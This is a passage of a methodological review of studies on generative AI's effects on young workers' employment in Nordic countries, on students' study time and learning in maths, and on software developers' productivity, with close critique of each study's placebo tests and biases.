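The placebo test adds no new information because it produces the same estimates as the main event study. Both give a separate estimate for every half-year, relative to the first half of 2022, and they differ only in the date labelled as the start.

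In a two-page summary, Lodefalk and colleagues report no effect at the placebo date. But the estimate for that half-year, the second half of 2022, is −1.3%, which is larger in size than the average effect they find after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that period. The dip disappeared in 2023, so it probably wasn't the start of the later fall, but it shows that gaps of this size can open without AI.

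A placebo date just before the real one can detect an abrupt change, such as a sudden drop when interest rates rose, but it is poor at detecting a slow trend. If the 5.5-point fall had built up evenly from July 2022 to March 2025, the gap would have been only about 0.8 points by the end of November 2022, which is smaller than its ordinary movements. A placebo date in 2022 also cannot reveal a different cause that began in 2024.

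A more demanding test would use a much earlier date, discard all data from after ChatGPT's release, and follow the false effect for as long as the real one took to appear. If the later data were kept, an average over everything after July 2022 would include the decline of 2024–25. The Swedish records are long enough for this test. An analyst could use the second half of 2019 as the base, pretend that ChatGPT arrived in January 2020, and follow employment to mid-2022. That is five half-years, the time the real decline took to reach 5.5%.

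Given the published range, no false start date could produce an effect larger than about 2.9 points, ignoring sampling error. This supports the Swedish finding better than the July 2022 test does, especially because the window includes the pandemic, but it would still miss any problem that arose only after 2023.

### Missing occupation codes

The Swedish data have such a problem, because the fall in young workers' employment appeared just as the share of workers without an occupation code began to rise. The tax records don't contain occupations, so Lodefalk and colleagues took them from an annual register, and the last year they used was 2023. The share without a code was about 10% until 2023, then rose to 15% in 2024 and 20% in 2025.

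Workers without an occupation code drop out of the analysis, and many others keep an old one. Suppose a student works in a shop in 2023 and joins a software firm as a developer in 2024. If the old code remains, the data would list the new developer as a shop worker, and the firm's exposed employment would appear to fall relative to the rest. The error in this example makes the decline look larger, although Lodefalk and colleagues argue that such errors would make it look smaller.

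Outdated occupation codes would also affect young workers most. People in their forties rarely change occupation, whereas someone who is 23 in 2025 may still be coded under the job they held at 21. Swedish students typically graduate at 27 or 28, so the 26–30 group would be affected as well. Outdated codes could therefore produce both the timing of the decline and its pattern by age.

Lodefalk and colleagues infer that most of the missing newcomers would have held less exposed jobs, because only 13% of the young people who first appeared in the data in 2023 were in the most exposed occupations, compared with 28% of all workers. This offers some reassurance, but the relevant comparison is with other workers of the same age, and the argument doesn't address people with outdated codes. They also write that their core results are strongest in 2023, when the codes were most complete, but the estimates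 for 2023 are slightly positive.

The raw figures add to the doubt. Between October 2022 and early 2025, before any adjustment for employers, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell 44% in the most exposed occupations and 11% in the others. This is a 37% decline relative to the other occupations, about twice the American one. Lodefalk and colleagues acknowledge that the missing codes explain part of the decline.

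A placebo test would show how much the outdated occupation codes affect the results. The researchers could treat 2019 as the last year with codes, apply those codes to workers in 2020 and 2021, and compare the results with those from the correct codes. If young workers' employment in exposed occupations appeared to fall only under the outdated codes, the 2024–25 decline would be suspect. They could also update the analysis with the 2024 occupation register, which they already cite for the share of women in each occupation.

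Even if the codes are sound, the 5.5% figure measures a change in ln(employment + 1), not the percentage of jobs lost. The regression uses this measure so that it can include employers with no young workers in a given exposure group, and about 70% of the observations for ages 22–25 are zeros. Suppose seven of ten employers never have a young worker in an exposed job, and the other three each go from five such workers to four. Employment has fallen by 20%, but the average change in ln(employment + 1) is 0.3 × ln(5/6), or −0.055. The measure also gives small employers more influence than a count of workers would.

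### Danish employers that adopted chatbots

An exposure score can't show whether the employers that cut hiring were using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured AI use directly in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2023 and late 2024, they surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and teaching, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. They linked the responses to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupations up to December 2024.

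Monthly event studies compared adopters with non-adopters in the same occupation, with November 2022 as the base month. Some compared individual workers and others compared workplaces.

Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. Those who used them without encouragement earned 4% more. Both premiums existed before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have caused them. Researchers who had only a survey, without the earlier records, could have attributed the premiums to chatbots, the same kind of mistake that the pencil test exposed in research on office computers.

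After November 2022, neither group's earnings changed noticeably relative to non-users'. The monthly estimates rule out effects larger than 3%, and the yearly estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. Users' earnings were already growing slightly faster before that date, and the yearly estimates remove this difference by giving users their own linear trend.

That correction can also remove part of a real effect that grows gradually, because the trend line is fitted partly to the later months. In Humlum and Vestergaard's results on changes of occupation, chatbot users worked more in their newest occupation than non-users did by December 2024, and the difference was about 4% of a full-time job. The yearly estimate for 2024 is only 1.3%, partly because the trend absorbs some of the change. The 2% limit on earnings is therefore less secure than it appears if the effect grows slowly.

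For entry-level jobs, the more important comparison is between workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots and those that did not. The early-career share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from a base of around 8%, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a point. About 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use, so if the share had fallen by an extra third of a point at all of their workplaces, that would account for 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the total decline.

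Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that adoption did not drive the decline. They compare adopting workplaces with the others, which serve as a placebo population, but many workers in those other workplaces also used chatbots. Where employers did not encourage chatbot use, offer training or provide their own chatbot, 41% of workers had still used one at work, compared with 76% where employers encouraged use without offering training or their own chatbot.

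Suppose chatbots reduce early-career employment in proportion to their use, by 6% at a workplace where everyone uses them. Employment would fall by 4.6% at the encouraging workplaces and 2.5% at the others, a difference of only 2.1%. A third of a point on a base of 8% is about 4%, which is larger than that difference, so the Danish study could find no effect even if AI had cut entry-level jobs at both kinds of workplace.

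Comparing adopters with non-adopters is also difficult because firms that encourage chatbot use tend to be younger and more productive, and might have expanded faster even without AI. A firm that hasn't adopted chatbots may stop hiring juniors too, because it expects to need fewer of them. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that this could explain some of the overall decline. Expectations about AI, rather than adoption, would then have caused that part of the decline.

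They doubt that adoption had large effects on non-adopters. The 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of all hours worked in Denmark, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. Both facts are weak evidence about entry-level hiring, because the share of hours covers workers of all ages and the survey could not reach people who failed to get a job in these occupations.

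*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a newer Danish study, does find an effect. It used an official survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023. Relative to each firm's earlier path, employment at these adopters had fallen 6% further than at non-adopters after two years, and 11% further by late 2025. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalent workers, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more.

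Comparing a firm with its own past avoids some selection problems but assumes that its earlier growth would have continued. If firms often adopt AI at the end of a growth spurt, their employment will fall below trend even if AI has no effect. At the adopting firms, employment was 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7% below in others. Employment in the other occupations is a rough negative control outcome, and the 7% gap suggests that part of the shortfall in exposed occupations had another cause, unless AI also reduced the need for staff in less exposed jobs. Bonin and colleagues could test the growth-spurt explanation by repeating the comparison for the same firms with a false adoption year before 2022.

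### No decline in Finland

*The Effects of Generative AI Are Not Yet Visible* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2024) followed Finnish workers for 20 months after ChatGPT's release. Employment changed similarly in exposed and less exposed occupations, and earnings rose faster in the exposed ones. A related 2025 study also compared whole occupations and found no effect on employment or wages.

Comparing whole occupations could hide changes within firms, so *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) applied the American study's firm-adjusted event study to private-sector records up to September 2025. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations had, if anything, increased relative to the least exposed. Worker counts without the firm adjustment also showed no lasting gap.

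The Finnish result is useful evidence against the idea that exposed jobs declined everywhere after 2022. But Kauhanen and Rouvinen present their estimates in graphs and, unlike the Danish study, don't state how large a decline they can rule out. Their firm-adjusted regression includes only firms with at least ten workers of the relevant age every month. That would exclude most small firms, which is where Bonin and colleagues found the effect in Denmark. This exclusion can't fully explain the Finnish result, because the simple counts of workers don't have the ten-worker minimum.

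### What could reconcile the results

The Danish and Swedish results conflict less than they seem to. Early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, and the Danish study tests the narrower question of whether it fell more where employers encouraged chatbot use. The Finnish and Swedish results are harder to reconcile because both studies compare occupations within firms by their exposure to AI.

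In a later article, Lodefalk and colleagues report that the Swedish decline barely changes when they reweight the data to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations and use the Finnish study's exposure score. Those differences are therefore unlikely to explain why the two countries' results differ, but these adjustments would not correct outdated occupation codes. They also report that the decline came mostly from lower hiring, with changes in departures only about a quarter as large. Missing occupation codes could also create that pattern, since new entrants are the most likely to lack one.

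Finnish firms may have adopted AI later. The share of employed Finns using it at work rose from 20% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, so an effect that takes two years to appear might not be visible by September 2025. Kauhanen and Rouvinen consider employment protection as another explanation, because American firms can dismiss workers more easily. But they point out that dismissal is also easy in Denmark, where the results don't resemble the American ones. Strict protection could also make firms more reluctant to hire beginners, as Lodefalk and colleagues suggest may be happening in Sweden.

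Norway's longer records help researchers check for earlier trends. In *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Facius and Iacono used register data from 2015 to March 2025 and a similar within-firm comparison. They found no robust evidence that AI had displaced young workers. With nearly eight years of data before ChatGPT, they could use several placebo dates, including some with more than two years of follow-up before the pandemic. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026), Iacono considers it too early for a firm conclusion and sees a tendency in the data that could make it harder for young people to enter the job market.

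To find out whether the countries differ, researchers would need to run the same model on all four registers, with the same exposure score, the same minimum firm size and occupation codes from the year in which each person worked. They would also need to report the largest decline each dataset can exclude. If Sweden still stood out, they would next need to link the registers to the date when each firm began using AI. Data on young people's field of study would also help, because it is available even for those who never get a first job. If AI is closing entry-level jobs, graduates in exposed fields should have more trouble finding work after local employers adopt it, but no more than before where employers have not yet adopted it.

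## Students' study time with and without supervision

Employment studies compare occupations that differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. School maths allows a closer comparison, because the same course contains problems a chatbot can easily solve and problems it can't. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used this contrast to examine whether students now spend less time on their work and learn less from it.

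The data come from ALEKS, an online maths platform that chooses problems to suit what each student already knows. More than four million students use it each year. The main dataset covers 3.2 million learning interactions between mid-2015 and the third quarter of 2025, in courses from Grade 5 (ages 10 to 11) to college algebra.

### Word problems and graph problems

A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and manipulate it on the ALEKS screen, so there is nothing to paste, and graph problems are therefore the comparison group. One researcher labeled 100 problems by hand, and a language model labeled the rest. The model's labels matched 86% of the researcher's.

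The regression is

average log time = *δ*(topic) + *τ*(quarter) + *β* × Word × QuartersAfter + error.

The *δ* terms account for how long each topic usually takes, and the *τ* terms for changes common to all topics. Word is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems. QuartersAfter is zero until ChatGPT's release and then rises by one each quarter. This is a difference-in-differences that assumes the effect grows by a constant amount, *β*, each quarter. For college students *β* is −0.0284, so after 11 quarters the time spent on word problems has fallen by 27% relative to graph problems (exp(11 × −0.0284) ≈ 0.73).

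| Age group | *β* per quarter | Change after 11 quarters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −0.0012 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −0.0086 | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −0.0341 | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −0.0284 | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

Grade 5 is close to a placebo population, because young children do less of their work alone and have less access to chatbots. The result rules out a fall as large as the one in college, but not a fall of 8%. It is weaker evidence against other causes whose effects also grow with age. For example, the table could look much the same if teenagers had become less willing to do long homework problems.

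The 11-quarter figures also depend on the assumption of steady growth. When Rismanchian and colleagues allowed the trend to curve, the model fitted the college data better and estimated a 42% fall. But it implied that students spent relatively longer on word problems for almost a year after ChatGPT's release, before that time fell steeply. They consider this implausible and keep the straight line. A slow start would not be surprising if few students used chatbots for maths at first, but it means the data don't closely tie the start of the fall to November 2022.

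Graph problems are a good comparison group only if AI doesn't change how long students spend on them. Newer models can read images, and some can operate a web browser, so students could use AI for graph problems too. If AI cut the time on word problems by 40% and on graph problems by 18%, the regression would show a fall of only 27% (0.60/0.82 = 0.73). The regression could also overstate the effect. Students who copy their algebra answers may later take longer on graph problems that need the same algebra, which would make the fall on word problems look larger.

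Rismanchian and colleagues report that students' time on graph problems stayed stable throughout, which is somewhat reassuring. However, they expect the boundary between the two kinds of problem to keep moving, so the same comparison may not work on data from 2026 onwards.

The regression has no term for individual students either. If stronger students began to choose different courses or topics after 2022, the average times could change without anyone working differently.

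### False start dates

To look for earlier trends, Rismanchian and colleagues discarded all data after 2022 and pretended that ChatGPT had arrived in 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021. They got these estimates of *β*:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College | +0.0071 | +0.0063 | +0.0055 | +0.0048 |
| High school | +0.0046 | +0.0041 | +0.0036 | +0.0031 |

All but the two estimates for 2021 are statistically significant among these eight, so the study-time analysis fails the test, though in the opposite direction to the main result. Before ChatGPT, college students were getting slower at word problems relative to graph problems, by 0.0071 log points a quarter.

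If that drift would have continued, the steady-growth estimate is too small. Subtracting the drift from the college slope gives −0.0284 − 0.0071 = −0.0355 a quarter. Over 11 quarters, exp(11 × −0.0355) is 0.68, so the estimated fall for college is about 32% instead of about 27%. The same calculation gives 35% for high school. Rismanchian and colleagues estimated the drift and the fall together and got larger falls of 35.8% for college and 37.0% for high school.

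They also warn that the earlier path looks partly cyclical, so the drift might have reversed without AI. Over the seven years before ChatGPT, the drift would have added up to about 0.21 log points, making word problems take 23% longer relative to graph problems. The regression measures the later fall against the average of those years, so a complete return to the 2015 level would look like a fall of roughly 10%, leaving about 19% for AI to explain. To account for the whole fall, the drift would have had to reverse and become four times as steep. This makes the case for an AI effect much stronger than in the American payroll study, where the earlier trend only had to continue to explain the result.

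### Supervised tests

The most informative falsification test uses a setting where students can't easily consult a chatbot. More than 400 American colleges use an ALEKS placement test to decide which maths course new students can take. Some students take the test under human supervision in a campus testing centre, and others take it remotely and unsupervised. If word problems had become easier, or students had become faster readers, response times should have fallen in both settings.

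Rismanchian and colleagues applied the same regression to 12.2 million response times on 70 questions, about 4.5 million of them from supervised tests:

| Placement test | Change in time on word problems after 11 quarters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | −11.6% | −16.3% to −6.5% |
| Supervised | 0.0% | −3.0% to +3.1% |

The supervised result is an unusually precise placebo test. An equivalence test would rule out changes larger than about 2.5% in either direction, roughly a fifth of the unsupervised fall. Neither setting had a significant pre-trend. Any rival explanation therefore has to affect students mainly when they are unsupervised.

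Some explanations other than AI might account for a change that appears only when students are unsupervised. A student who has lost patience with long texts may skim them at home but read carefully in front of a supervisor. Rismanchian and colleagues write that the pattern does not indicate a general change in motivation, but supervision could hide this loss of patience. That explanation is less likely because students who take the placement test remotely also have a good reason to try. Students could also be getting answers from friends or websites, though that help would have had to increase after 2022 and mainly for word problems.

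Supervised and unsupervised students may also differ. Students usually take a first test unsupervised, practise on the platform, and then take the test again. A lasting difference between the groups would not bias the result, but a change in who gets supervised could. Suppose colleges worried about chatbots began to send weaker students to testing centres in 2023. If those students needed more time for word problems, they could offset a general speed-up and bring the supervised result to zero. Repeating the analysis on colleges that never changed their supervision policy would help to check for this bias.

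The test also supports the 11.6% fall in time spent on unsupervised placement tests more directly than the larger fall in study time. The study-time finding comes from another dataset, with different students and problems and no supervised sessions for comparison. Researchers could test it the same way by comparing ALEKS sessions in a monitored classroom with sessions at home.

### What students remembered

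Spending less time on homework is not harmful in itself, because students who get a clear explanation from a chatbot could learn as much in less time. Rismanchian and colleagues measured learning with questions in the placement test that check whether students have retained what they practised.

The platform normally chooses questions to match a student's earlier answers, so the share of correct answers is a poor guide to knowledge. But it assigns 1 question in 30 independently of those answers. In supervised tests, these questions provided 6,698 observations on 66 items from the third quarter of 2020 to the end of 2025. The regression is the same as before, with the log odds of a correct answer as the outcome.

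The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% over 11 quarters, relative to graph problems (*p* = 0.037). If 80% of students used to answer correctly, the odds were 4 to 1. A 25% reduction lowers them to 3 to 1, so 75% would now answer correctly. The education think tank FutureEd described the result as a fall from about 80% to about 60%, but that would cut the odds by more than 60%.

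This estimate is much more fragile than the ones for time. Its 95% interval runs from a 2% to a 44% reduction, and it is based on fewer than five observations per question per quarter on average. When Rismanchian and colleagues modelled the effect as a single step instead of a steady decline, the *p*-value rose to about 0.06. It was 0.056 when they compared the estimate with those from randomly shuffled problem labels, and 0.027 when they shuffled labels only among problems of similar difficulty.

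The false start dates add little support. Rismanchian and colleagues report estimates of about zero for all four dates but give no standard errors. Because the retention records start in mid-2020, false starts in 2018 and 2019 both test the same thing, whether there was a steady trend from mid-2020 to the end of 2022. If each of those ten quarters had the same number of answers, that test would have only about a 16% chance of detecting a trend as steep as the claimed effect.

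The last test applies the same regression to 3,223 answers from unsupervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% (*p* = 0.021). Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI is likely to explain why scores fell under supervision and rose without it. In their account, students learned less because they copied answers while studying, then used a chatbot to hide the loss on unsupervised tests.

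This test checks whether the effect has the predicted sign. It isn't strictly a falsification test, because AI can affect the result in both settings. It helps rule out any single cause that would move supervised and unsupervised scores in the same direction, such as a change in the questions. But two separate causes could produce the same pattern. Students who missed school during the pandemic may read less well, which would lower their supervised scores on word problems more than on graphs. Chatbots could meanwhile raise unsupervised scores without harming anyone's learning. The supervised response times are slight evidence against this explanation, since weaker readers would probably have needed longer for word problems.

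A better test would link study and retention directly. If copying answers causes the loss, students should forget most on the topics where their study time fell most. Rismanchian and colleagues can't follow individual students from one dataset to the other, but they could compare topics. Outside researchers might be well placed to run this test, because four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth has interned there. Anonymised data are available on request. The company could gain from evidence that its interactive problems resist AI, although the results also imply that ALEKS credits some students with knowledge they don't have.

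### Trials of AI help with learning

A randomised trial can show whether access to a chatbot reduces learning without relying on graph problems or supervision policies. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran one with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised it, and they then took an exam with no books or devices. Their class determined what help they had during practice:

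| Help during practice | Practice marks, relative to notes only | Exam marks, relative to notes only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| GPT-4 tutor told to give hints, not answers | +127% | No detectable change |

Exam scores fell by 0.054 from an average of 0.321 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.022. The 95% interval for the loss is about 3% to 30% of that average. If average marks are treated as shares of correct answers, the odds of a correct answer fell by 23%, close to the 25% in the ALEKS data. This similarity makes the ALEKS result more believable, but both estimates are imprecise, and the ALEKS average includes students who never use a chatbot.

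The results for the hint-giving tutor also help to rule out the possibility that laptops or the novelty of a chatbot lowered exam marks by distracting students. Comparison with the notes-only classes can't rule this out, because those classes had no laptops. But students with the tutor used the same laptops and interface as the other chatbot group, and their marks did not fall.

Bastani and colleagues then asked whether the ordinary chatbot's errors had misled students, since it answered only about half the practice problems correctly. If so, students' scores should have fallen most on exam problems that matched the practice problems where the chatbot's reasoning failed most often. They did not, which points to copying as the more likely cause. This matters for current use because newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths but are just as easy to copy from.

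Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues included a negative control outcome in a larger trial, described in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026). They randomly assigned more than 6,000 American middle-school students to practise one of two topics, with or without an AI tutor designed to withhold answers. A week later, every student took a test on both topics. If the AI group scored higher only because its members tried harder on test day, they should have done better on both topics.

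Among students who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, 40.2% of those with AI correctly answered the main question on the topic they had practised, compared with 37.0% of those without it (*p* = 0.065). The *p*-value implies a standard error of about 1.7 points for this 3.2-point gain. On the topic they had not practised, which serves as the control, the difference was close to zero. If the control comparison is about as precise, it could miss a bias as large as the gain, so neither the gain nor the test of it is conclusive.

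Ordinary chatbots don't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed a random half to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that half scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 standard deviations. Some of this gain may reflect cheating. Students in the AI group more often admitted to breaking the test rules, and excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. On a second test a week later, in which nobody broke the rules, the AI group scored 3.9 points higher (*p* = 0.068).

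Study time may explain much of the difference between this trial and the ALEKS results. Both groups in this trial studied for about 33 minutes, so students with AI used the time they saved to read and search. Students at home can stop when they finish their homework. A trial that holds study time constant can't measure the main change that Rismanchian and colleagues found.

Planned teaching with AI has produced even better results. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld et al., 2026), a review updated every two months, combines 37 studies of AI in maths teaching and estimates an average gain of about half a standard deviation. The gains were larger where AI supplemented a teacher's instruction. Such studies test planned lessons, so they provide little evidence about what students do with a chatbot when left alone.

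How students use AI seems to matter as much as whether they have it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments that people gave up sooner and performed worse once AI help ended. According to Contractor and Reyes, those who asked for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than those who asked for answers. *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026) found no overall change in exam results among students who studied with AI, but those who pasted in more practice questions did worse.

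However, the comparisons between kinds of user are not randomised, so students who paste in questions may have been less interested in the subject to begin with. The same doubt applies to *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which follows 26,811 Chinese secondary students as they adopted AI at different times. After adoption, homework time fell by 30%, close to the fall in the ALEKS data, and scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished homework unusually fast with high marks, while those who kept working for as long as non-users lost little.

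A student who is losing interest in school might start using AI, rush homework and do badly in exams, all for that reason. Researchers could test for this by choosing a placebo date before adoption and checking whether exam scores were already falling, but this would miss a sudden loss of interest at the time of adoption. A stronger design would randomly assign students to receive either hints or full answers from the same chatbot and let them decide how long to study.

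## Software developers' output

Researchers have estimated AI's effect on programmers using randomised trials, adoption records, a government ban and a company order. Their results range from tasks taking 19% longer to a 180% rise in coding activity. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates published between 2022 and 2025. The average gain was 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Only the laboratory gain was statistically significant. Studies with a low risk of bias averaged a gain of 0.08, compared with 0.50 for the others, although chance could explain the difference (*p* = 0.089).

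### Developers who would not work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, run by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR asked 16 developers to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster.

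The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or more pieces of work. But the trial ran from February to June 2025, and coding tools have changed a great deal since then.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the 10 developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

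METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but saves 5% on the other 60. The average saving is 23%. If the developer keeps 20 of the 40 tasks that AI speeds up most out of the study, the average saving on the remaining 80 is about 16%. Those 80 are still assigned at random, so checking that the two groups of tasks are similar would not reveal that any were missing.

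Researchers would need to know which tasks and developers were missing from the trial. Project records show which tasks participants completed outside it, and developers could forecast AI's benefit for all their tasks before choosing which to submit. METR also has some evidence about the missing developers, because the first trial measured AI's effect on all 16 original developers. If the six who did not return had benefited more from AI than the ten who did, that would suggest selection, but with only about 15 tasks per developer, the comparison would be very imprecise.

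Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. This is more serious because it undoes the randomisation. Suppose AI has no effect and each group has five one-hour tasks and five five-hour tasks, so both groups average 3 hours. If developers abandon two of the long tasks in the group without AI, that group's average falls to 2.5 hours, and AI appears to make tasks take 20% longer.

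The simplest check is to compare the share of tasks finished in each group. Forecasts of task length made before random assignment would also be a good negative control outcome, since the assignment cannot have affected them. If the finished tasks in the AI group had longer forecasts than those in the other group, developers had probably dropped long tasks from the other group. METR adjusted for forecast difficulty in its first trial, which would remove much of this bias but not the part due to tasks that turned out harder than expected.

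METR thinks its second trial probably understates AI's benefit. That would be true if developers held back the tasks where AI helps most. But developers can only hold back the tasks where they expect AI to help most, and in the first trial their expectations were wrong even about the direction of the effect. Researchers could check whether AI saved more time on the submitted tasks where the developer had forecast a larger saving.

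### Adopting a tool when a project gets busy

Studies based on adoption records don't need volunteers, but developers still choose when to adopt a tool. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. It dated adoption from the first commit (a saved set of changes to the code) that included a Cursor configuration file.

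They matched these projects to 1,380 others that used the same programming languages and had similar histories but never adopted Cursor. The match was imperfect. Before adoption, the Cursor projects averaged about 10,100 recorded events and the others about 2,400. However, projects varied so much that this gap was only 0.17 standard deviations.

After adoption, commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, and then the gain disappeared. Over the whole period, commits were up by a statistically insignificant 3%, while lines of code added were up by 29%. Two other estimation methods gave increases in lines added of 54% and 83%. Code complexity and warnings from automated code checks also rose and stayed higher, but one of the three methods showed no such increase.

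He et al. suggest that developers were excited at first, then became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. But a tool that did nothing could appear to produce the same temporary rise in commits. Suppose a team normally makes 20 commits a month. As a launch approaches, it makes 31 commits one month and 23 the next, then returns to 20. If the team starts using Cursor at the beginning of this rush, Cursor will appear to raise commits by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second.

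Estimates for the months before adoption can expose this bias if the rush starts early enough. If the team had already made 26 commits in the month before it adopted Cursor, an event study would show a 30% increase before anyone was using the tool. He and colleagues tested the period from six to two months before adoption and found no significant difference. But they had matched projects partly on activity in those months, which makes the test easier to pass.

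They left out the final month before adoption because developers may try Cursor before adding a configuration file. This is a good reason, since the true effect in that month may not be zero. But the start of a rush would also be easiest to see in that month, and no month before adoption can reveal a rush that begins in the month of adoption.

The way the study dates adoption adds to the problem, because a project can't adopt Cursor in a month with no commits, whereas a comparison project may be idle that month. When He and colleagues kept only months with at least one commit, or at least ten, the effects were weaker but did not disappear.

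A more direct test is to see what happens when developers adopt a tool that doesn't use AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) included two such tools in a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, who was unlikely to be using the same AI tools.

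| Tool adopted | Change in commits, first week | Long-run change |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Pro | +137% | +14% |
| Docker | +413% | +23% |
| AI autocomplete | +87% | +36% |
| AI agents that work alongside the developer | +259% | +109% |

GitHub Pro and Docker are negative control exposures. The bursts of activity in the first week show that developers adopt tools when they are busy, which Demirer and colleagues call activity bias. Most of each burst faded within about five weeks. The long-run gain from AI agents is far larger, and subtracting the whole Docker estimate would still leave 86% of it. The Docker estimate may also overstate the bias, because Docker can make developers more productive and some who adopted it in 2025 may have started using AI agents too.

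The evidence for autocomplete is weaker. Demirer and colleagues conclude that GitHub Pro had no long-run effect, but their estimate, based on only about 1,200 adopters, is a 14% gain. If results vary as much among these adopters as among the 14,000 who adopted autocomplete, the standard error is about 10 points. Subtracting the GitHub Pro estimate would reduce the autocomplete gain from 36% to 22%, with an interval from about 2% to 42%.

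Demirer and colleagues also compare their autocomplete estimate with three company trials reported in Cui, Demirer and colleagues' *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2026). Across 4,867 developers, access to an AI coding assistant raised completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of about 10 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%, so the trials are consistent with an effect of either 36% or 22%. They cannot be used to check the much larger estimates for agents.

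The estimates for agents depend heavily on occasional programmers, because they average each person's percentage change. Commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had been making about 0.4 commits a week, and by 62% among the most active quarter, who had been making about 21. The increase in total commits would therefore be much closer to 62% than to 109%.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

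Developers do not choose the date of a government ban, so it is less likely to coincide with their busy periods. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late April. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared GitHub users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 people in total. It compared the four working days from 27 to 30 March with the four from 3 to 6 April, just before the Easter weekend.

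The ban had no significant overall effect on whether a user produced anything on a given day. The estimate was an increase of 0.6 percentage points on an average of 23.1%, with an interval from −0.9 to 2.1 points. Relative to that average, the interval runs from a decrease of about 4% to an increase of about 9%.

That range is consistent with ChatGPT having been quite useful. If one developer in ten used it, and it made them 25% more likely to produce something each day, the ban would have lowered the average by only about 2.4%. The drop would have been smaller if some users got around the ban. Searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, jumped after the ban began, and GitHub's AI assistant Copilot remained available.

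Users with newer accounts, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky treat as less experienced, appeared to do better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something rose by 1.9 percentage points, or about 8%, though this was significant only at the 10% level. A measure of how many of their proposed changes project owners accepted showed a highly significant rise of 0.012, against an average of 0.026. Experienced users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Beginners may have done better without ChatGPT because the early 2023 version made mistakes they struggled to spot, or because it distracted them.

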